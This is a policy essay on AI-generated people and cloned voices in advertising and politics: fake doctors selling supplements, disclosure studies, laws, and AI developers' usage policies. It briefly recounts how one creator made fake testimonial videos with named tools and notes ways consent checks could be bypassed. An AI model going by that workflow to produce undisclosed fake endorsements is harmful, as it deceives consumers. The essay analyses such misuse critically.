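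Authorised clones could also make a dishonest call more effective without making it more acceptable. A voter who has never had a phone call from a party leader has good reason to be suspicious when one rings and asks for her by name. She has less reason after a season of authorised messages in that leader's cloned voice. A forger could then imitate those calls, including the opening notice, but change the message. The notice that the voice was AI-generated would be true, but the voter could not tell whether the leader had approved the message.

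## Virtual influencers and AI-made people in advertising

An advertiser can invent a person instead of asking a real one for permission to use their face or voice. The ad's honesty then depends almost entirely on what the advertiser tells the audience and what the character claims. Advertising is also a good place to look for the effects of respected companies setting an example, because famous brands were using virtual influencers years before anyone could generate a lifelike person for a few dollars.

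### From characters to witnesses

Lil Miquela, a computer-generated young woman, appeared on Instagram in 2016. Her makers let followers argue about whether she was real until 2018, when the account announced that she was a robot. Other virtual influencers followed, openly presented as fictional. Rozy, from South Korea, won over 100 sponsorships and endorsements in one year and earned nearly $1 million in 2021. Louis Vuitton, Tiffany and Nike have used virtual influencers. Followers who know what Miquela is also know that somebody else writes her endorsements.

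The August 2025 issue of American Vogue carried a two-page Guess advertisement with a blonde model in two summer outfits. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Outrage erupts as Vogue runs Guess ad with AI-generated model*, a small line of text in the corner read "Produced by Seraphinne Vallora on AI." Seraphinne Vallora, a London agency, invented two models for the campaign. The photography magazine Aperture noticed that the model's face changed slightly between pictures and that her skin looked plastic, but most readers don't study adverts that closely. They had only the small print to tell them that the model was invented, whereas people know this about Miquela because she is famous.

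Much of the anger was about issues other than deception, such as job losses. One TikTok user quoted in ABC News' *Controversy stirs over AI generated 'models' in new Guess ads* said that models and photographers would all be out of work. Guess would have faced that complaint even with a larger label. Dawn's *An AI model in Vogue?* (2025) points out that Guess was also not the first to put an AI model in Vogue, whose Portuguese edition had featured one in June 2024.

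The Guess model implied only that the clothes look the way they do in the ad when someone wears them. But Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers, promotes a health product. Besides milking cows and baking bread, she recommends Modern Antidote, a drink mix that supposedly removes "industrial waste" from the liver. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that her account didn't disclose that she is AI-generated. The mix costs just under $50 a jar, and nobody has tested it in a clinical study.

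Synthetic testimonials are worse than synthetic models, even when the same software makes both. An AI-generated model can still give viewers a rough idea of how a dress looks. But if an AI-generated customer says she felt better after taking a supplement, her testimony is false and worthless as evidence, because she doesn't exist and never took it. A label would disclose that she is artificial, but her statement would still be false.

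Some sellers use AI-made characters that don't look real. *The new frontier for ads is racist cartoon AI musical microdrama* (Andrew, 2026) describes a commercial for herbal supplements in which a cartoon landscaper sings about getting a family's secret of longevity from the wife of a "Jewish billionaire heir". Viewers won't mistake him for a real customer, but the ad is antisemitic, and they may still believe that the herbs prolong life.

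### Doctors from an avatar library

Invented doctors are the best-documented misuse. The security company ESET found more than 20 TikTok and Instagram accounts where fake health professionals sold supplements and wellness products. One "doctor" praised a natural extract as better than the weight-loss drug Ozempic, but the link led to an Amazon page for "relaxation drops". In January 2026, Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* identified more than two dozen accounts with a combined total of over 8.5 million followers or subscribers. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* reports that The New York Times later found hundreds of ads with AI doctors and wellness influencers, many aimed at older women.

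The supplement brand Rosabella offers the clearest view of how people make these videos, because its promoters boast about them on YouTube and a competitor has sued its parent company. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a tutorial by Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand. He copied a script from another account, used Google's Veo 3 and the avatar service HeyGen to generate two women, and gave one of them a voice from ElevenLabs. The video got 1.3 million views, and he said it earned him $67,420. He also advised making the avatar about the same age as the customer. The competitor, Humann, sued in February 2026, alleging that the parent company had directed hundreds of videos, many with fictitious doctors. The parent company replied that Humann had alleged no facts showing that the company induced or materially contributed to what the creators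 did.

The supply channel clearly links these videos to respectable uses, because both rely on the same software. ESET traced one "gynaecologist" who claimed 13 years of experience to the stock avatars of a legitimate app that influencers use to produce more videos. Evidence that the sellers were following the example of Miquela or Guess is much harder to find.

Mallory DeMille, who studies the wellness industry, told 404 Media that the men behind Rosabella came from dropshipping, or selling goods online without keeping any stock. She said that AI videos like theirs reuse stories that had worked for human wellness influencers, many of whom make unfounded health claims without consequences. If Rosabella's promoters learned from anyone's example, it was probably from real people who lied about supplements.

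The dates also suggest that the Guess ad in Vogue did not start the misuse. Science Feedback (2026) traces reports of AI doctors selling unproven supplements back to March 2025, five months before the ad. DiResta (2024) had already studied 125 Facebook pages that posted AI-generated images, including pages that gave false identities or sold fake products. Miquela and Rozy came earlier, but they are also a poor explanation, because brands had been paying virtual influencers for years before fake doctors became a common complaint, and in between the software became cheap and good. Critics could answer that people may have followed the example only once they could afford to. That is possible, but then cheap tools would explain the timing, and the example would explain, at most, how readily people used them.

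The best evidence that norms play a role comes from Melanskia's owner, Josemaria Silvestrini. Asked about customers who dislike AI avatars, he said his company was "always thinking about how to evolve as norms develop around this". He evidently regards the rules as unsettled, and he spoke openly to a newspaper about an account that didn't disclose its use of AI to its own followers. But he didn't say that a famous brand had reassured him. He was attracted by the chance to bring new ideas into his marketing, for which he relies on more than three dozen independent creators.

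A large company can also pay for fake people without setting an example for anyone. *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Edwards, 2026) reports research by Online Risk Labs, a Czech non-profit, on the shopping site's "partnership ads" in the EU and Britain, in which a company pays to spread a creator's post. The researchers think 73 of Temu's top 100 creators are probably fake, including "Ya Lili", whose posts had over a billion views in 16 months. The evidence is circumstantial. For example, some accounts kept changing their names, and some sold to Europeans from Russia or China. Temu may not have known, and Luke Stillman, a media consultant, thought it might be "lazy, not sketchy". Either way, Temu's money would have rewarded the people who ran these accounts, even if they didn't care what Temu considered acceptable.

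### One file in eleven

*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes Resemble AI's October 2026 study of Facebook and Instagram ads. Resemble, one of the voice cloning companies whose safeguards Consumer Reports tested, also sells software that detects fakes. It searched Meta's public ad library for the names of 509 companies and ran 37,768 images and videos through its own detector, which labeled 3,379 of them "Fake", or about one in 11. Of the flagged files that Resemble then sorted by content and style, 70 percent were made to pass as real photographs or footage and 46 percent showed a person. Only two of the 3,379 came with ad text that mentioned AI.

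Some of these ads came from retailers, affiliates, and scam pages using a brand's name as bait, because a search for a company's name finds those too. Resemble separated these out and based its figures for brands on 28,463 files from 389 companies.

The count of two is also too low as a measure of disclosure, because Resemble looked only in the ad copy. That leaves out Meta's own AI notice, which appears in the ad's information menu, according to ContentGrip's *Meta adds AI ad labels as synthetic creative becomes routine*. It also leaves out any line printed on the picture, like the one in Vogue. Some of the 3,379 files probably had one of these notices, but very few people will read a label if they have to open a menu to see it.

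Resemble says "Every rate is a floor", mainly because it didn't scan the sound in most ads. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, where it did scan the sound, it detected 62 of the 142 fakes by sound alone. But the rates are a floor only if the detector seldom mistakes real pictures for fakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine files, about 350 of the 3,379 it flagged would be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent, more than half would be false alarms. Resemble sells detectors, so it has an interest in a high count, and outsiders would need to check a sample by hand to know which error rate is closer to the truth.

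The finding about disclosure holds despite this problem. If half of the flagged files were genuine, the advertisers would still have mentioned AI in the text of only two ads out of roughly 1,700. But the study can't establish how many customers were invented, because the detector also flags manipulated pictures. The total may therefore include many real products on artificial backgrounds, which few people would call deceptive.

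It also doesn't show a trend. University of Kansas' *Study finds only about half of AI-generated ads are labeled as such* (2023) covers an earlier analysis of 1,375 ads, but the two samples are too different for a comparison to be much evidence that disclosure has collapsed. The earlier researchers looked at automated "programmatic" ads on news sites and search engines as well as social media, before today's video generators existed.

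### What disclosure costs an influencer

Advertisers have a commercial reason to make their invented people lifelike and not disclose that they are AI. In *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, Wang, Jung and Bapna varied how human a virtual influencer looked and whether the ad disclosed that she was AI, in a field experiment with over 1.8 million consumers. More human-looking influencers got more engagement. Disclosure reduced clicks and the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, especially for the very realistic influencers. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt let down when the disclosure contradicted their expectations.

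Smaller experiments on trust mostly agree. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) reports two experiments with 245 and 429 American women aged 18 to 34 who use Instagram. Participants found a virtual influencer with a prominent disclosure less credible than a human influencer or a virtual one with a subtle disclosure. Lower credibility was associated with a worse opinion of the brand and less intention to buy. In *Are they humans or are they robots?*, people in the United States and Brazil trusted the brand less after learning that its influencer wasn't human. *The AI disclosure effect* (2025), a thesis with 364 Generation Z participants, found that trust and willingness to engage fell when people learned the truth late.

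By contrast, EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* reports a test by the research firm MediaScience in which labelling video ads didn't significantly reduce liking for the ad, memory of it or choice of the brand. The 900 Americans in the test saw ads with one of four labels or none. If the five groups were equal, each had about 180 people, which is too few to rule out a modest loss. Labels may also do less harm to commercials than to influencers' posts, because viewers already assume that the actor in a commercial is reading a script, whereas an influencer's recommendation is valuable because it seems sincere.

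People can still be persuaded by an influencer they know is artificial. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes research that linked people's sense of social connection with an AI influencer to their intention to buy what she promoted.

Wang, Jung and Bapna's most relevant result for normalization is that the penalty reversed among people who had already interacted with virtual influencers. These people engaged more with very realistic influencers who were open about being AI than with less human-looking ones. Familiarity may have made them more comfortable, or they may have sought out virtual influencers because they already liked them. Even if familiarity explains the result, they had become comfortable with influencers who disclose that they are AI, which gives advertisers less reason to hide it. The experiment doesn't test whether the same people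 would also forgive a fake who pretended to be human, which is the question critics care about.

### What the law forbids

American, New York and European rules each catch a different part of the problem.

| Rule | What it applies to | What it requires | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews and testimonials | Testimonials that misrepresent that the person exists or used the product | Don't use them | October 2024 |
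| New York General Business Law § 396-b | AI-made performers in commercial ads who seem human but aren't recognisable as anyone real | A conspicuous disclosure | 9 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Deepfakes, among other AI content | A disclosure that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |

Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. Since 2023 the guides have covered endorsers who only appear to be people. A clear label may stop an ad from presenting an AI-generated customer as real, but the ad could still be deceptive if she says that a powder cleared her skin.

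New York's law requires ads to disclose synthetic performers whether or not the ad is misleading, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). The Guess ad would need a conspicuous notice if it ran there today, and small print in a corner might not be enough. The law doesn't cover digital replicas, which are copies of real people and raise separate legal problems (Protzmann, *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, 2026). No other state had passed a similar law by the summer, though California was considering one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*.

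The penalties are small. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) lists them as $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Chang says he made $67,420 from a single video, so a seller with similar earnings could pay the higher fine every time and keep most of the money. The law will matter more to a company like Guess, which would suffer more from the embarrassment than from the fine. It may also affect some smaller sellers, since Silvestrini said before it took effect that he was working with lawyers to comply.

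The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles *existing* persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, so an advertiser could argue that the definition doesn't cover an invented customer. A regulator might reply that the ad still resembles an existing object, the product she is holding, or that the scene looks like a real event. Consumer law may decide many cases without settling that question. Stuart Lester, a London advertising lawyer, told Edwards that passing off fake accounts as real individuals is misleading in Britain and, he strongly suspected, in the EU.

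Resemble collected its ads in September 2026, when all of these rules applied. It couldn't tell where most of the ads had run, so its figures don't show how many broke any of the rules.

### Telling example from cost

A framework from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, calls for disclosure when synthetic humans could mislead a reasonable consumer (IAB, 2026). Advertisers seem less committed to disclosing them. When Advertiser Perceptions (2026) asked advertisers in January when it was most important to disclose AI, 40 percent chose the use of AI-generated people or voices, 52 percent chose cases where a law or platform requires it, and 17 percent said every time.

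The public has got used to seeing AI ads but hasn't come to like them. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 79 percent of Americans said they had seen ads in the past month that looked AI-made. Forty-nine percent viewed the use of AI in ads negatively and 19 percent positively, and young adults were the most critical. A single survey can't show whether disapproval used to be even higher. Some brands now make money from the dislike. Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem* describes an ad for the underwear brand Aerie, which had promised not to use AI-generated bodies or people. In the ad, Pamela Anderson prompts a chatbot for models, who turn out to be real people.

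The effect of cheap tools will be hard to separate from the effect of companies' example, because the companies that set the example often supply the tools. In 2026 Meta announced that brands would be able to create customer-style videos with AI avatars on its platforms (EMARKETER, *Meta ramps up genAI powered ad creation as marketers weigh consumer trust*, 2026). A small seller who then makes a fake customer may do so because the tool is cheap, or because Meta's offering it makes the practice seem acceptable.

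An experiment with people who buy advertising could separate the effect of a respected brand's example from the effect of price. Researchers would ask several hundred marketers to commission an ad for an imaginary skin cream, using real customers, labelled AI customers or unlabelled AI customers. Half of the marketers would first read about a respected brand's labelled AI campaign. Independently, half would be offered AI video at a low price and half at a price close to that of filming. If reading about the brand led more marketers to choose unlabelled AI customers at the same price, that would be evidence for the critics' view. If only the price mattered, or if the brand's example moved marketers towards the labelled version, that would count against it. A further group should read about a brand that got the reception Guess did, because advertisers who hear of an example usually also hear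 how the public reacted.

Advertising records could show whether the same thing happens outside an experiment. The EU requires large platforms to publish their ads, so researchers could find when undisclosed AI people first appeared in each product category and check whether they became more common after a leading brand in that category openly used one. If fake models increased among Guess's competitors but not in other categories where the tools work equally well, cost would be unlikely to explain the difference. An increase in fake doctors wouldn't be evidence of the effect, because no respectable brand had openly used one first.

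The Rosabella lawsuit might provide more direct evidence about the supplement sellers. Humann alleges that the company coached creators through a private channel on Discord, a chat service. If those messages come out in court, they will show how the coaches persuaded newcomers. In the public videos, the pitch was mostly about earnings, and in one the company's founder handed Chang a Rolex.

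## What developers' usage policies should allow

Harry Chang made his supplement video with software from Google, HeyGen and ElevenLabs. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) already forbade "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", which could well cover invented women recommending a health product. But the rule does little to stop sellers who expect nobody to check whether they follow it.

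Usage policies probably influence campaigns, charities and public bodies more than swindlers. These customers often buy commercial tools under their own names, and losing an account would embarrass them. Critics also worry about the example these customers set, so the rules for them matter even if swindlers ignore the policies.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its policy into effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ElevenLabs last updated its policy on 9 October, and Google's dates from December 2024. The table also includes Synthesia, which sells videos with AI presenters (avatars).

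| Company | Consent of the person imitated | Telling the audience | Political use | Exemptions and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Needed if the likeness could pass as authentic | No general labelling rule | No campaign messaging at scale | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |
| Anthropic | No separate rule, but privacy law applies | Needed for chatbots and for synthetic media of candidates | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction |
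| Google | Where the law requires it | Needed when an imitation would otherwise deceive | No deceptive claims about democratic processes | Possible for art, education, science, documentaries and public benefit |
| ElevenLabs | Live voice check | The company is adding a watermark | Blocks the voices of candidates and officials | Government bodies need written approval |
| Synthesia | Needed for a custom avatar | Customers may not remove watermarks | Certain plans, with a consenting person's avatar | Clearly labelled internal training and role-play |

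Small differences in wording affect what a policy forbids. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A picture of a senator as a superhero would pass, but a realistic fake with a faint label probably wouldn't, because many viewers would miss the label. Google's policy forbids impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so a customer who leaves off the label can still argue that he didn't mean to deceive, as Eric Adams might have done about his calls in Yiddish.

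Anthropic's *Usage Policy* exempts satire only if the maker clearly discloses it. That is stricter than the satire exemptions in state law, which Bruce Blakeman's campaign cited as a reason not to disclose. But because Claude mostly writes text and code, Anthropic's rules are more likely to affect a fake's script or distribution software than its voice or face.

The oddest clause, in Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy*, bans misleading impersonation only in content made on "non-enterprise" plans. Enterprise customers still can't commit fraud or violate anyone's right to control the use of their likeness, but it is hard to see why the ban should depend on the type of subscription.

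The Senate Republicans' video of Chuck Schumer, which had a small label and was made without his consent, would fare differently under each policy. OpenAI would presumably refuse it as campaigning. Synthesia would refuse it for lack of consent, and ElevenLabs tries to block voices like his. Google's and Anthropic's rules on impersonation might allow it if the label was clear. Both companies also forbid misleading political content, but reviewers could easily disagree about whether Schumer's invented grin was misleading.

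A campaign refused by one AI company can go to another or run an open-source model on its own computers, but it still needs somewhere to show the result. Rules for advertisers and uploaders therefore cover fakes that no developer's policy can. Google's *Political content* rules require advertisers in some regions to complete verification before running election ads. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* forbids unauthorised impersonation that may mislead viewers, though YouTube considers whether a video is parody or features a public official. One violation it lists is using an AI version of someone's voice, with false metadata, to pass off a fake speech as real.

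### What each kind of rule can stop

Developers mostly rely on five kinds of rule: blocking an output, requiring consent, requiring a label, banning a whole field such as campaigning, and admitting only approved customers.

Blocking is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't rely on the customer's honesty. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a safeguard called "No Go Voices", which compares uploaded samples with the voices of public officials, candidates, celebrities and other well-known people. This block works before anyone hears the fake. But the company has to know whom to protect, and a candidate for county commission may not be on the list. The block also can't distinguish a forger from a comedian or from the official herself.

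A consent rule can protect people who aren't well known if the company checks that they have consented. ElevenLabs once only asked users to tick a box, but it now compares an uploaded voice with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. However, its *Safety* page mentions technological verification only for the Professional Voice Cloning tool, so the company's other cloning tools may still be easier to misuse. On the same page, ElevenLabs admits that safeguards will sometimes block honest users and miss dishonest ones.

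Consent does not protect the audience, who may still think they are hearing a real recording. Requiring a label addresses that and leaves customers free to say what they want. But people miss labels, crop them out and are swayed by fakes even after reading them, and a campaign may gain by leaving the label off. Developers can discourage such omissions by putting a hidden mark in the file themselves and recording which account made it, because a consultant who knows the file can be traced has to assume a higher chance of getting caught.

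Bans on a whole field, such as political campaigning, are easy to apply evenly to both parties. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid anyone, not only official campaigns, from using its services for campaign robocalls, segmented messages, public-facing campaign chatbots or fake endorsements. Campaign staff may still use them to analyse data or draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. But the ban also stops an honest campaign from using the company's tools to send voters a disclosed AI translation of a candidate's speech, and it doesn't cover deception outside politics, such as a fake doctor selling drops.

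Synthesia instead lets only enterprise customers with a custom avatar make political content, a policy announced in *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* (Voica, 2024). The company verifies these customers' identities, requires consent from the person behind the avatar, and has reviewers check the content. It has a similar rule for news. The company therefore knows whom to blame if something goes wrong, but even an honest volunteer group is excluded if it can't afford an enterprise plan.

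### Looser in one place, tighter in another

If respectable use were making AI companies complacent about deception, their rules should have loosened since 2024. They have moved in both directions.

Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced this with narrower bans on deception, disruption, and voter and campaign targeting, because users had complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The election section of the current policy no longer mentions targeting. These changes loosened the rules considerably but kept the ban on deception, and the complaints Anthropic cited were about ordinary writing, not imitations of real people.

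ElevenLabs, by contrast, tightened its rules after a scandal. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, its website allowed clones of politicians' voices if listeners could clearly tell that they were hearing a parody. Someone then used its software to make the fake Biden call. The next month, according to GZERO Media, the company added a list of forbidden voices that included candidates for president and prime minister in the United States and Britain. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) went further, banning campaigning and mimicking any candidate or elected official, which ruled out even honest parody.

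In December 2024, Google added exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, though it said the update didn't introduce new policies or change enforcement. The changes look more like companies correcting particular rules than a general decline in disapproval. They are also weak evidence about norms, since a company may tighten a rule to avoid a lawsuit or loosen one to win customers.

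### A borrowed voice and a borrowed face

OpenAI has tried two ways of letting people use someone's likeness. It limited Voice Engine, its voice cloning system, to a small group of partners, but built Sora, its video app, for the general public.

In March 2024, OpenAI showed that Voice Engine, which could already supply the preset voices in its products, could also make custom ones. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024) reported that OpenAI was moving slowly "due to the potential for synthetic voice misuse" and gave no date for a general release. In June, OpenAI explained that it also wanted to make people aware of what synthetic voices could do. One of its goals was to phase out voice-based authentication, which uses a customer's voice as a password.

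OpenAI now sells custom voices to customers it considers eligible, who must apply through its sales team. According to OpenAI, the speaker must record one of a set of consent phrases and a sample for the model to copy. As with Descript's similar check, someone could get past this one with a clone from a less strict company. OpenAI also lets all customers of its programming interface create a voice from a written description. It doesn't require a consent recording for this, which is reasonable because the method doesn't start from anyone's voice. But someone could still use it to fake a testimonial from a customer who doesn't exist.

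The slow release kept one good voice-cloning tool away from anonymous users, but the public could still clone voices because ElevenLabs was already selling the technology. One company's caution helps most when its tool is clearly better than the alternatives or when competitors follow its example.

Sora was a much bolder experiment. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced the app on 30 September 2025, along with a more realistic video model that could add matching speech. Users could scan their faces, generate realistic videos of themselves and let others use their likeness, according to iAfrica. OpenAI first called the feature "cameos", but renamed it "characters" after a company named Cameo won a legal challenge. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025.

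Scanning your own face is a form of consent, but an unusually open-ended one if strangers can use the result. Someone who is happy to appear in a friend's joke might be horrified to find herself endorsing a diet pill. An actor who licenses her likeness to an avatar company faces a similar risk, which is why Synthesia forbids most customers to suggest that the actor behind a stock avatar holds the opinions in the script. Usage policies should at least treat permission to use someone's face as separate from permission to attribute opinions to that person.

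AP (2026) reported that Sora had raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere, but Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the app's closure to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products. According to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026), OpenAI was also winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney and dropping plans to put video generation in ChatGPT. Civil society critics complained that people harmed by Sora videos still had no redress. Closing the app doesn't fix that, because copies stay on other sites.

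Sora's website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end of access for developers. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests Sora may return. Since OpenAI seems to have closed it mainly for business reasons, the closure isn't evidence that sharing likenesses by consent failed. Better evidence would be how many people withdrew their likeness after seeing what others did with it, and how often they got the videos removed.

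### What the three views recommend

People who think respectable uses of deceptive AI make its misuse more acceptable should want developers to refuse to imitate people realistically without their consent, even if the result is labeled. They should want the strictest enforcement for the best-known customers, whose example has the most influence. Cartoonish fakes would worry them less. They would also favor a ban on campaigning, though it would also block uses that imitate nobody.

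Defenders of disclosed use would make disclosure the main condition. They would have developers let a campaign imitate its opponent if the label was impossible to miss, and close the account of any campaign that hid or shrank the label. Their argument works only if labelling is common, so they need developers to enforce this rule consistently.

Those who emphasise tools and incentives would rather developers spend money on verifying identities, blocking the cloning of likely victims' voices, tracing files to accounts and reporting fraud to the police. They consider it more important to stop a stranger with a stolen card from cloning a grandson's voice than to regulate what a national party may do with a labelled video.

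Developers can write a sensible rule about deepfakes of opponents without settling whether labelled deepfakes make hidden ones more acceptable. The evidence that they do is thin, so it is a poor reason for a ban. But Clark and Lewandowsky found that a fake can still sway viewers who believe a warning that it is fake, and labels can be cropped out. The person imitated hasn't agreed to these risks. That seems reason enough to refuse to make realistic fakes of living people saying or doing things they didn't, unless they consent.

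Campaigns lose fairly little from the refusal, because they could still put an opponent's real words over a picture. They could also still use obvious caricature, which a developer should allow with a notice on the image itself. The line between caricature and realism will sometimes be hard to draw, and some people will reasonably object to private companies drawing it for political speech. Their objection is stronger against one dominant company than against one of many, because a campaign with many suppliers can use another.

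### A health department's phone calls

Suppose a city health department wants to phone residents about free vaccinations. Its director, Dr. Lena Ortiz, speaks only English, and the department wants her cloned voice to deliver the message in Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Haitian Creole and Mandarin.

OpenAI would require the department to qualify for custom voices and Ortiz to record the consent phrase. The calls wouldn't count as campaigning unless they urged people to vote for a hospital bond. A clear announcement would satisfy Google's rule. Anthropic's rules would apply if Claude held the conversation. Claude would have to tell people at the start that it is AI, and a qualified person would have to review any advice about a caller's own symptoms before Claude gave it.

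ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires government bodies at any level to get written approval first, so the department couldn't simply open an account. ElevenLabs' safeguard for officials' voices might also block Ortiz. Synthesia bans robocalls and other unsolicited messages, so the department couldn't use it unless residents had signed up.

A developer should first ask why the calls need Ortiz's voice. Residents who don't speak English need the message in their own language, and many have probably never heard her speak. Five human speakers, or an ordinary synthetic voice introducing "a message from the health department", would serve them just as well without imitating anybody. If the department has good reason to think people know and trust her voice, the developer should approve the calls on these conditions.

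| Risk | Condition | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts words in Ortiz's mouth | She approves each script in writing, and a fluent speaker checks each translation | She relies on the checker for languages she can't read |
| Residents think she is speaking to them | The first sentence, in their language, tells them that a computer is imitating her voice | Some hang up, and some don't understand |
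| A recording circulates without the announcement | The file carries an inaudible mark, and the message repeats the disclosure and gives the date | Most people won't check for a mark |
| The city uses her voice for something else | Approval covers this campaign only, and access ends when it does or when she leaves her job | Earlier recordings still exist |
| A fraudster imitates the calls | The department publishes every recording and script, and the calls never ask for money or personal details | People who never see the published page may still believe a fake |

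The announcement matters more than the mark because residents hear it without doing anything. It should state explicitly that Ortiz doesn't speak the language. Otherwise the calls would give the same false impression as Adams's did. The department might lose some listeners in the first few seconds. It could measure how many and switch to human speakers if the loss was large.

Repeating the disclosure in the same sentence as the clinic's address would make it harder to cut out without losing the address. The department should also test whether the inaudible mark survives a phone line and a recording on a cheap handset. Even if it does, the mark would only help to show where a genuine call came from. A forger could use other software to make a call without the mark, so its absence wouldn't prove that a call was real or fake.

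If a recording circulates without any announcement, the immediate harm is small. Listeners would wrongly believe that Ortiz speaks Vietnamese, but the vaccination information would still be correct until the date passed. The more serious risk, which India's authorised calls also carried, is that residents who are used to hearing from Ortiz may be less suspicious when a fake Ortiz asks for an insurance number. Reporters and relatives can check recordings against the published scripts, and the promise never to ask for personal details helps residents recognise a fake, but neither measure removes this risk.

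The developer can't waive the law either. Under the FCC's ruling, calls to mobile phones would generally need residents' prior consent, so the department should start with people who have already asked for health messages.

### Whether trusted institutions should get exceptions

The case for exceptions is that a developer can find out who runs a health department, hold it to a contract and embarrass it if it breaks the terms. A health department also has more to lose than an anonymous customer. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* describes how Synthesia combined consent with checks when content was created and still had to deal with grey areas, where it presumably helps to know the customer. Treating everyone alike would mean either giving swindlers access to powerful tools or keeping those tools from people who would use them well.

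But the reputation that makes an institution trustworthy also gives its example more influence. If critics are right about norms, an exception for a famous charity does more damage than one for an unknown company. Respectability isn't a reliable guide to honesty, either. Few institutions have a higher standing than the White House, yet it posted a picture altered to show Nekima Levy Armstrong crying. ElevenLabs' rule therefore makes sense, because it treats government status as a reason to ask more questions.

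Other policies leave more to the company's judgement. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners after considering who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they offer. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Neither company commits in its policy to publishing these terms, or says there whether an agency could get permission to run undisclosed fake people. Some contracts may need to stay private for security reasons, but outsiders can't tell a justified exception from a favour to a large customer unless the company publishes at least the general kind of use it has approved.

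Passing an identity check is a good reason to give a customer access to a tool, such as one that can clone an official's voice or send thousands of messages, but not to let the customer hide what it is doing. Residents who hear Ortiz speaking Arabic are as mistaken when a city deceives them as when a swindler does, and possibly more so, because they have less reason to doubt the city.

A few legitimate uses depend on surprise. A bank might test whether its staff would transfer money on the orders of an AI clone of its chief executive, and announcing the test would ruin it. A developer could allow this if the executive agreed, the transfers weren't real and the bank told the staff immediately afterwards. An exception for police deception or foreign propaganda is much harder to defend, since the people deceived might not find out for years, if ever.

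Small applicants should be able to meet any requirement a developer sets for an exception. A tenants' association that wants to send an announced message in its chair's cloned voice may have no sales contact and no budget for an enterprise plan, but it can supply a consent recording and publish its script as easily as a city can. People also need room to make fun of the institutions that govern them. If ElevenLabs lets the health department clone Ortiz's voice, it should also let a local comedian do an exaggerated, clearly announced impression of her, even though she would probably never agree.
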